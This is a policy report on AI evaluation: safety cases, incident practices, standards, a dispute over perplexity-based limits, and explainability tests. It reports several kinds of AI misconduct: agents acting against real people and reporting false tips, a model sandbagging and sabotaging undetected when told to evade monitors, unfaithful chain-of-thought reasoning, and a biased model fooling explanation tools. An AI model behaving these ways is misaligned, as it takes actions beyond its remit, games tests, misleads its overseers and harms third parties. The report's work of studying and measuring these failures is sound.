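A threshold usually covers one ability, but a decision to release a model depends on many considerations, which a **safety case** brings together. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in one setting, in training or in use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

The author starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not noticeably help unskilled criminals break into company networks", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. One argument could be that the model lacks the ability, with the 59 failed runs as evidence. Another could be that criminals could not use the ability even if the model had it, because expert testers needed weeks to find a jailbreak and the developer closes suspicious accounts quickly. The author also has to list the assumptions, such as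 that the testers tried hard enough, the model did not underperform on purpose, and nobody will steal the weights. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then point to the assumption they reject.

Two arguments give more assurance than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose the argument about ability has a 10% chance of being wrong and the argument about safeguards has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 2%. But if one overconfident team ran both sets of tests, or the model behaved unusually well because it recognised the tests, that chance could be as high as 10%. A reviewer should therefore look for causes that would undermine several arguments at once.

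AISI has been trying to make safety cases practical for AI developers. In 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model lacks cyber abilities. In February 2025 it published papers on using safety cases to carry out the plans in companies' safety frameworks, and in May 2025 it published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its employees, and again before release.

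The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI developer under pressure to launch could make the same mistake. An outside reviewer with access to the model and the raw results would help, but would still need agreement on how much evidence is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI and that new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management frameworks or may even undermine them.

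### Shared practice and government guidelines

Agreement on evidence often begins with shared tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and suggest that it could become the industry standard. Shared software makes results easier to compare because it settles many details that a written method leaves open, although a bug in it would affect everyone's results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. The Network's guidance of July 2026 and NIST's draft AI 800-2 partly address this complaint.

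A government guideline adds official authority to shared practice. Two documents from October 2026 show how experience from testing can turn into such guidance.

The first came from AISI on 12 October, three weeks after the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. It sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent and proposes to develop them further with companies. It draws on three years of testing and AISI's work with partners such as CAISSI.

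AISI's own incident in July supports the point about timing, because the agents acted against real people during a test, with no customers involved. An institute that examined only finished products would miss this kind of risk. AISI describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

AISI hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. It could not impose them, and it depends on the same companies for access to their models. Writing guidance with these companies should make it more practical, but may also make it less demanding.

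### The ten practices on incidents

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on CAISI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models and on older NIST guidance for cybersecurity incidents. Members of NIST's consortium gave feedback. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary AI incident practices*, the agencies had in mind especially advanced agents that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards.

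The agencies group the practices into five stages. Leaving out the technical controls, they ask for the following:

| Stage | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Assess the risks before a run, rehearse the response, involve outside auditors, and start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do, watch for unexpected activity, and test whether the monitoring works |
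| Respond | Stop the activity, preserve the evidence, and have people verify the key facts |
| Recover | Check that containment works before restarting, and document the decision and the remaining risk |
| Report | Notify affected parties and the government, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate |

AISI had already done much of this after its July incident.

The document's definitions may be its most useful part for measurement. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. If an agent deletes files because an attacker hid an order on a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed and exclude it. If the agent decides on its own to use somebody else's password, the action can count. National Law Review distinguishes a control incident, where the AI system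 is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where the system is the target. The document also defines a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Without definitions like these, nobody can tell whether incidents are becoming more common. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga writes that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026. His own tally exceeds 80. Undisclosed cases and different ways of counting may each explain some of the gap.

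His main objection is that the agencies addressed the organisations that run agents and neglected the agents' victims. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The objection is only partly fair, because the agencies do ask organisations to notify third parties whose systems an agent has compromised. But he also reports that a false tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. Under wording such as "as early as feasible", organisations could argue that delays like these are acceptable. A standard would need a deadline in hours or days, and a rule for when the clock starts, before an auditor could check compliance.

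### Zero drafts and formal standards

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written for NIST, uses the international definition of a standard, which requires consensus. Consensus here means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, so a few determined members can delay a text for a long time.

NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to speed up the start of this process. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it in further rounds before submitting it to a standards organisation (NIST, 2025). The pilot began in March 2025 with two topics, the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and datasets. NIST took comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025. It planned a general framework for choosing suitable tests for a particular system, compatible with existing and future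 international standards. A zero draft gives a committee something to start from and lets people comment even if they cannot afford to attend its meetings. It is not yet a standard, and the committee can rewrite or reject it.

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In December 2023 the two organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate is not evidence of what a particular model can do. Lane cites a NIST finding that relatively few of SC 42's projects have been about measurement and none covered the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

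ISO normally allows 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard. If a committee had started work on a cyber test in December 2023 and taken 36 months, it would be publishing the test now. Over that period, models have gone from failing at simple multi-step attacks to solving Zero Energy, so the standard's pass mark would probably be useless on the day of publication.

Europe has had similar trouble. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Under that proposal, a bank that screens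 loan applications with AI would have until December 2027 at the latest to meet them. Even if the standards were finished on schedule, they would mostly apply to high-risk uses such as loan screening and would do little for tests of frontier models.

The slowness is a good reason to keep fast-changing details out of standards, but standards are still useful for things that can outlast many generations of models, such as the definition of an incident, rules for calculating a confidence interval and the required contents of a test report. A standard could fix these and refer to a separate list of tests and pass marks that an institute updates every few months. The institute would then control the tests and pass marks, which matter most to developers, so some committee members would probably resist.

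They are numerous enough to do so because companies supply much of the expertise and time. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's work through the Appia Foundation to make companies' safety practices compatible across organisations and countries. OpenAI has also called on Congress to adopt mandatory national rules based on capability, with common testing requirements.

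This does not prove that companies weaken standards. Companies know how the systems work, and a committee without them could easily write a test that no one can run. They also disagree with one another, and a developer with strong safeguards may want strict rules for its rivals. The larger danger is that a committee will have only the companies' data when it sets a threshold. Institutes can help because they have tested models from several developers. Even a table of anonymised results would let consumer groups and small firms judge whether a proposed pass mark is demanding.

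It is also hard to tell whether a standard has done any good. Lane finds no shared method for measuring this and suggests comparing organisations that a standard affects with similar ones it does not. She warns that standards can do harm as well, for instance when governments use them to keep foreign products out of a market.

### How a document gets legal force

A voluntary document can matter in court even if no law mentions it. National Law Review expects the ten practices on incidents to become the benchmark for whether a company designed and used AI reasonably. If an agent damaged a hospital's records, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer had ignored advice from three federal agencies. The developer could answer that its own method was just as good, and a court would decide. Such lawsuits lead to compensation after the damage, and the threat of being sued may persuade other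 companies to take precautions.

Public promises can have a similar effect. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the companies' September 2026 agreement with the White House is not legally binding and has no penalties, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public commitment. This would be easier if the commitment contained a number. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust" than that it had skipped a promised test.

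Some laws require thresholds but let developers choose them. METR quotes provisions of California's Senate Bill 53 that require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework covering how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The unreached tier is useful because the company commits to a threshold before it has a model that crosses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. The regulator can check whether a company follows its own thresholds, but two companies can set different ones for the same danger.

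The EU's AI Act gives the strongest effect to **harmonised standards**, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The bank with the loan screener could use another method, but it would have to show that the method meets the law. Many companies will follow the standard because it is safer and cheaper to defend. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself under certain conditions.

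No harmonised standard exists for frontier models, so the code of practice fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 and soon endorsed it as adequate. Developers can rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations, but it does not give them the formal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Unlike NIST's guidelines, the voluntary code is backed by a law that applies whether or not a company signs.

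### The dispute over perplexity

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether one number could serve as the basis for limits on AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put forward the idea in November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it has not seen, and a lower number is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the loss:

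loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gave four such tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, its loss would be 0.66 and its perplexity would be e⁰·⁶⁶, or about 1.9.

On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At around 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

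Loss has advantages over the benchmarks used in most safety policies. Developers already track it, and it has stayed informative through several generations of models while benchmarks became saturated. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which limits on computing power miss. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that. On these figures, most of them would fall outside California's definition, although several were among the most capable models in the world. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a lower threshold that covers more models.

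A standard needs a measure that is comparable across companies, and loss currently isn't. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that scores depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a document into 1,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. If another company's tokenizer cuts the same document into 800 tokens, a model that predicts the document equally well will have a loss of 1.00 per token. That difference is almost as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that excelled at mathematics. Evaluators could largely solve this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still have to agree on a text that no company had trained on and that did not favour one company's speciality.

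It is harder to fix the weak link between loss and ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve scientific problems and write code. IT之家 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with ability measured by an index that Anthropic uses internally:

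| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, along with the problem of comparing companies, and asked for other measurements alongside perplexity. The companies therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

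Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure by making their models look worse on the test. A developer could leave some material resembling the reference text out of pretraining and teach the missing skills later. Even an honest developer would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would leave the loss unchanged. Kaplan warns that faulty rewards at this stage can teach models to chase scores or pursue unintended goals, so the limit could push companies towards a riskier way of making progress.

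Nobody can yet derive the right threshold from the harm it should prevent. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A government could still choose 0.70 as a precaution, but it would have less evidence than a road authority setting a speed limit, which has accident records for many speeds. There are no comparable records yet for models below 0.70. The measurement would also have to be precise, because OpenAI's next expected window is only 0.06 below the level where its mathematical results began. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that its test data is fairly small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its published curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

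According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up AI research, and resident outside auditors. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These quantities are closer to the danger that both companies want to avoid, AI improving itself without human control, but they are also harder to define. One company might count the share of code that AI writes and another the share of research decisions it makes, and the two figures could differ widely.

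Both proposals come from companies that the limits would bind, and most of the public measurements so far are the companies' own. A national institute could choose a secret reference text, measure each model's loss per character on it, and run the ability tests on the finished model. To measure the loss, it would need the probabilities the model assigns before its later training, but the published American access agreements do not promise testers anything beyond ordinary outputs.

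## Benchmarks for explainability

Loss and perplexity describe a whole model. An applicant whom a bank has refused needs an account of one decision, and a benchmark for explainability has to score that account. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's view of what a good one requires. For the loan screener, their four principles would mean the following:

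- **Explanation**: the system gives some reason or evidence for the refusal.
- **Meaningful**: the applicant can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy**: it is the reason the system actually refused her.
- **Knowledge limits**: the system makes recommendations only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. A screener built for people on salaries should decline to judge a farmer.

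*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips et al., NIST, 2021) sets out the principles of explanation, meaningfulness, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. The first requires only that a system give an explanation, so even a false one satisfies it. The second and third can be measured, as usefulness to the reader and faithfulness to the system. Stability, which the paper discusses under accuracy, can also be measured by checking whether similar cases get similar explanations. Phillips and colleagues found too little work on the fourth principle to review.

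A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A printout of every calculation would be faithful but useless to most applicants, and a bank that sent everyone the same letter would give stable explanations that didn't reflect individual decisions. Phillips and colleagues concluded that humans' explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable, so a loan officer's stated reasons may be no more faithful than the system's and are not a reliable standard for judging it.

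### Why attribution methods disagree about a loan

For models that score or classify, the commonest explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. Suppose the screener starts with a 10% chance of refusal. It adds 60 points if the applicant has high debts, a missed payment or both, and 20 points for certain postcodes. An applicant with all three gets 90%. Three reasonable methods divide the blame differently:

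| Method | High debts | Missed payment | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| LIME, staying close to the application | 6 | 6 | 20 |

Removing the debts alone changes nothing, because the missed payment still adds the 60 points. SHAP, which uses a method from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the three features could be added. Debts add 60 points when they come before the missed payment and nothing when they come after it, so their average is 30.

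LIME makes many altered copies of the application and fits a simple model to the results. In the table, each feature stays in 90% of the copies. When the debts are removed, the missed payment therefore usually remains, so LIME attributes only 10% of the 60 points to the debts. If each feature stayed in half of the copies, LIME would give the same answer as SHAP.

Each of these methods is correct for a different question, and the applicant's own question may be different again. If she wants to know whether paying off her debts would get her the loan, the SHAP figure of 30 is misleading, because her chance of refusal would stay at 90%. A counterfactual explanation would be more useful to her because it identifies a change that would have altered the decision, in this case having both low debts and no missed payment.

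### Testing an attribution

The most common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions. If f(x) is the model's output for application x, and k is the number of top-ranked features, then:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k features)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top k features)

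A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, since the output should fall when the important features go, and a low sufficiency score, since those features should be nearly enough by themselves. For the loan, the results in percentage points are:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, top feature | 0 | 20 |
| One at a time, top feature | 20 | 60 |
| SHAP, top two | 60 | 20 |
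| One at a time, top two | 20 | 0 |

SHAP loses on comprehensiveness and wins on sufficiency when the number of features, k, is one, but the results are reversed when k is two. A supplier that is allowed to choose k and the formula can therefore choose which method wins.

Researchers often avoid choosing k by removing features one after another and measuring the area under the resulting curve. They do the same while putting the features back, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the first area from the second to get a single score. But a model usually needs a replacement for each removed value, so "removing" the debts could mean setting them to zero, the average, or a random number. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice.

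*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) tested SHAP, a method that regulators and banks know well, by replacing features with random numbers. SHAP's average score for putting features back was lower than that of a random ranking. This may be due as much to the random numbers as to SHAP, because a bank would never receive many of the applications that such a test creates.

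Artificial applications also make cheating possible. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a biased model detected the altered copies that tools such as LIME produce and applied a different, apparently unbiased rule to them. The explanation then described that rule, while the model still applied the biased one to real applicants. A tester should therefore build the copies from real applications and keep them secret from the supplier.

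**Planted ground truth** avoids part of the problem. The tester builds a model whose workings are known and checks whether the explanation recovers them. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with a set of small tests, much as programmers test parts of a program separately. But knowing how a model works does not always settle which explanation is correct. In the loan example, someone who knows the screener's rule exactly could still defend either 30 points or 0 for the debts. The clearest tests use a feature that the model ignores, such as the applicant's customer number. An explanation that gives this number 15 points is wrong under any definition. Passing such a test on a small model is only indirect evidence that the explanation method works on the bank's larger one.

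Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence, because two methods can share a flaw, and the three in the table disagree without any of them being wrong. A stability check is useful mainly as a warning. If an extra £1 of income changes the main reason from debts to postcode while the score hardly changes, the bank should not send the letter. Testers should also run the opposite check, scrambling the model's internal numbers and confirming that the explanation changes, since an explanation that stays the same was not describing the model.

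### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

A language model can write its own explanation, either in the reasoning it produces before an answer (its chain of thought) or in the answer itself. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to list every calculation inside the model.

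The best-known test plants a hint. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a suggested answer added, such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The details of scoring matter. In *CRoS* (2026), the testers use only questions that the model first answered correctly, and their hints always point to a wrong answer. The score is

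acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 80 of 200 questions and admits the hint's influence in 20 of those cases, its rate is 25%. Open-ended questions are better than multiple choice for this test because a model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint it was given about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, so these figures are not a reliable guide to current ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models over 41,832 runs and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. According to the paper, these rates depend on the method used to decide whether reasoning acknowledges the hint, so comparing them with the 2025 figures is unsafe.

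Test results also depend on whether the tester reads the model's reasoning or only its final answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a reader who saw only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced it. In 11.8% of influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the influence. A model could therefore score well on a test of its reasoning while the applicant, who sees only the answer, gets an explanation that leaves out the real cause.

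Barez and colleagues cite work arguing that the hint test can overstate unfaithfulness, although they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. The test also stops working as models improve. If a stronger model switches its answer on only 8 of the 200 questions, its score depends on those eight cases, and a model that never switches can't be scored.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends a set of tests because a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. Giving the model hints reveals justifications that it made up after reaching its answer. To find out whether the model uses its written steps at all, testers can alter or delete some of them and see whether the answer changes. If performance drops when testers reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, the exact wording was carrying information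 that a human reader would miss. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports the full set of tests.

### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a more practical approach. If an explanation is faithful, it should help somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and had each model explain its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a related case that differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

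normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37% for all 18 models. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

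But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related case wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma where continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A bank's screener could similarly discriminate while citing a neutral principle, though in the income task the researchers found that sex, race and age did not make misleading explanations more likely.

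This test suits the loan screener well because it needs no access to the model's internals, uses realistic cases, and still works on models whose answers don't change when hints are planted. Its main weakness is that language models made the predictions. An explanation that helps five language models may not help an applicant, so a tester should repeat part of the exercise with people.

According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), explanations, like answers, can vary from one run to the next, so the tester should also repeat the runs. The paper adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the bank should test the screener with the same request for an explanation that it will use with real applicants.

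### Using reasoning to monitor a model

Developers also read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, a different use that needs different evidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to judge another model's analyses of security flaws. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer. On 59 test cases they chose the exact label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three tested models, they identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

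In their other experiment, a monitor that read a model's reasoning detected that a hint had changed the model's answer. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result was no evidence that reading the reasoning had helped. Any test of monitoring needs to compare the monitor with a rule like this.

The newest models are making such monitoring harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.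 According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remains legible.

A rule requiring banks to show applicants the model's reasoning could therefore become less useful with each new model. Many researchers already rely too much on that reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the reasoning was unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 14 of 35.

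### Studies with people

Phillips and colleagues describe two ways to test whether people understand a system. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts how the output would differ if the input changed. A third approach is to have people do a real task with and without explanations and compare their accuracy.

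In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated explanations of an AI system's verdict or of its uncertainty as more helpful than no explanation. The difference was about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. However, participants reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), which is when an explanation could prevent the most harm.

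*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this more directly. Participants saw the AI's prediction and then its explanation, and knew that the system had been right about 76% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right. The odds ratio for the difference was 0.83, but its interval, from 0.37 to 1.86, is so wide that explanations could have been considerably more helpful, or considerably less, when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

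One reason for weak results may be that explanations often tell people what they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that, when people judged whether a review was positive or negative, almost none of the explanations gave them information they lacked. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to see what they miss. More detail does not always help. Phillips and colleagues cite a study of house prices in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the full version overloaded them.

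*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people worse at recognising architectural styles, both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone.

An evaluation for the bank should measure whether loan officers catch the screener's mistakes. Suppose the screener is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, officers accept 85% of its correct recommendations and reject half of the wrong ones, so 78% of final decisions are right. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct recommendations but reject only 30% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy rises to 82%, so the explanations would look like a success if this were the only figure reported. But officers now catch far fewer errors, and an applicant whom the screener wrongly recommends refusing is less likely to get the loan than before.

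A trial should therefore report the two rates separately. It would need about 385 independent judgements of wrong recommendations in each group to detect an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught. A large bank or a benefits agency could afford that, but it would be too expensive to repeat for every update.

### What governments ask for now

Singapore has gone furthest in building explainability software. Its AI Verify toolkit can run SHAP and two methods that plot how a model's output changes with one input, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. These tools work on images and on tabular data, such as loan applications. They do not establish that their explanations are faithful, so a bank could include a SHAP chart in its report without anyone running a removal test. For generative AI, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* offers a tool for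 documenting a company's processes. The tool records what the company says it does.

AISI Japan's guide to evaluating AI safety, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024, updated July 2026), includes example questions for developers. AISI Japan suggests checking whether a system displays the grounds for its output, such as sources or internal states, and whether it can show users its step-by-step reasoning. For agents, it asks whether the operator can obtain the chain of thought and can detect goals that change or information that goes missing between steps. The agent questions are practical, but a system with fluent, false reasoning could pass the others, because they mostly establish that an explanation exists, which is only the first of NIST's principles.

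India's work is at the research stage. In 2024 the IndiaAI Mission, which now hosts the country's institute, selected a project by the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune and the company Mindgraph to develop explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security, but the project does not require anyone to pass a test.

*Statement 27* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to perform "explainability and transparency testing as per the requirements", which leaves each project to write its own requirements. In Britain, the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which set digital policy for departments, published *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025). It lists explainability among the qualities that government teams must consider when they test AI.

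Some laws also impose duties on private companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires providers of high-impact AI, which includes loan screening, to have a plan for explaining results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as technically possible. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither law sets a method for measuring whether an explanation is true.

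The EU's Court of Justice came closer to setting a test for explanations in February 2025, when it ruled on the case of an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract after an automated credit check. The court said that, under data protection law, sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. An outsider can check this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, by rerunning the system with the changed data.

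The international standards committee also published ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025, which describes aims and methods for explainability but sets no score that a system must reach. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez argue in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* that existing standards are too general to specify what an explainable system must do, and they offer a scoresheet for doing so.

### Which tests are ready to be required

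A government could now require a **counterfactual check** for systems that make decisions about people. The tester takes a random sample of 1,000 refusals, changes only the facts that each refusal letter gave as the reason, and counts how often the system's recommendation changes. In the loan example, the letter "your debts are too high" fails because changing the debts leaves the chance of refusal at 90%. A letter that names both the debts and the missed payment passes if the bank's cutoff for refusal is 50%, because changing both lowers the chance to 30%.

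The rule should limit how many reasons a letter may give, or banks will list every possible reason. It also needs a check, such as the paired applications that differ only in postcode, to find causes that the letters leave out. A regulator should publish results from several banks before it chooses a pass mark, since nobody yet knows what a good rate is.

The other tests differ in how far a rule could rely on them:

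| Test | Reasonable requirement today |
|---|---|
| Removing top-ranked features | Report results for several values of k and several replacement values; no pass mark |
| Planted feature that the model ignores | Pass or fail for the explanation software |
| Stability and scrambled-model checks | Run both and investigate failures |
| Predicting related cases from an explanation | Report the gain and the share of highly misleading explanations |
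| Planted hints | Report the number of switches, the acknowledgement rate and the scoring method; no pass mark |
| Trial with people who use the system | Require before large public deployments, with errors caught as the main outcome |
| Agreement between methods, or user satisfaction | Do not accept as evidence of faithfulness |

Planted hints are a poor basis for a pass mark because a developer could train a model to mention obvious hints without making the rest of its reasoning more faithful. The prediction test is harder to game if the tester keeps the related cases secret, and an institute could run it through an ordinary customer account. It is the best candidate for a shared benchmark of language models' explanations, once someone has shown that explanations that help language models predict also help people predict.

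## Benchmarks for interpretability

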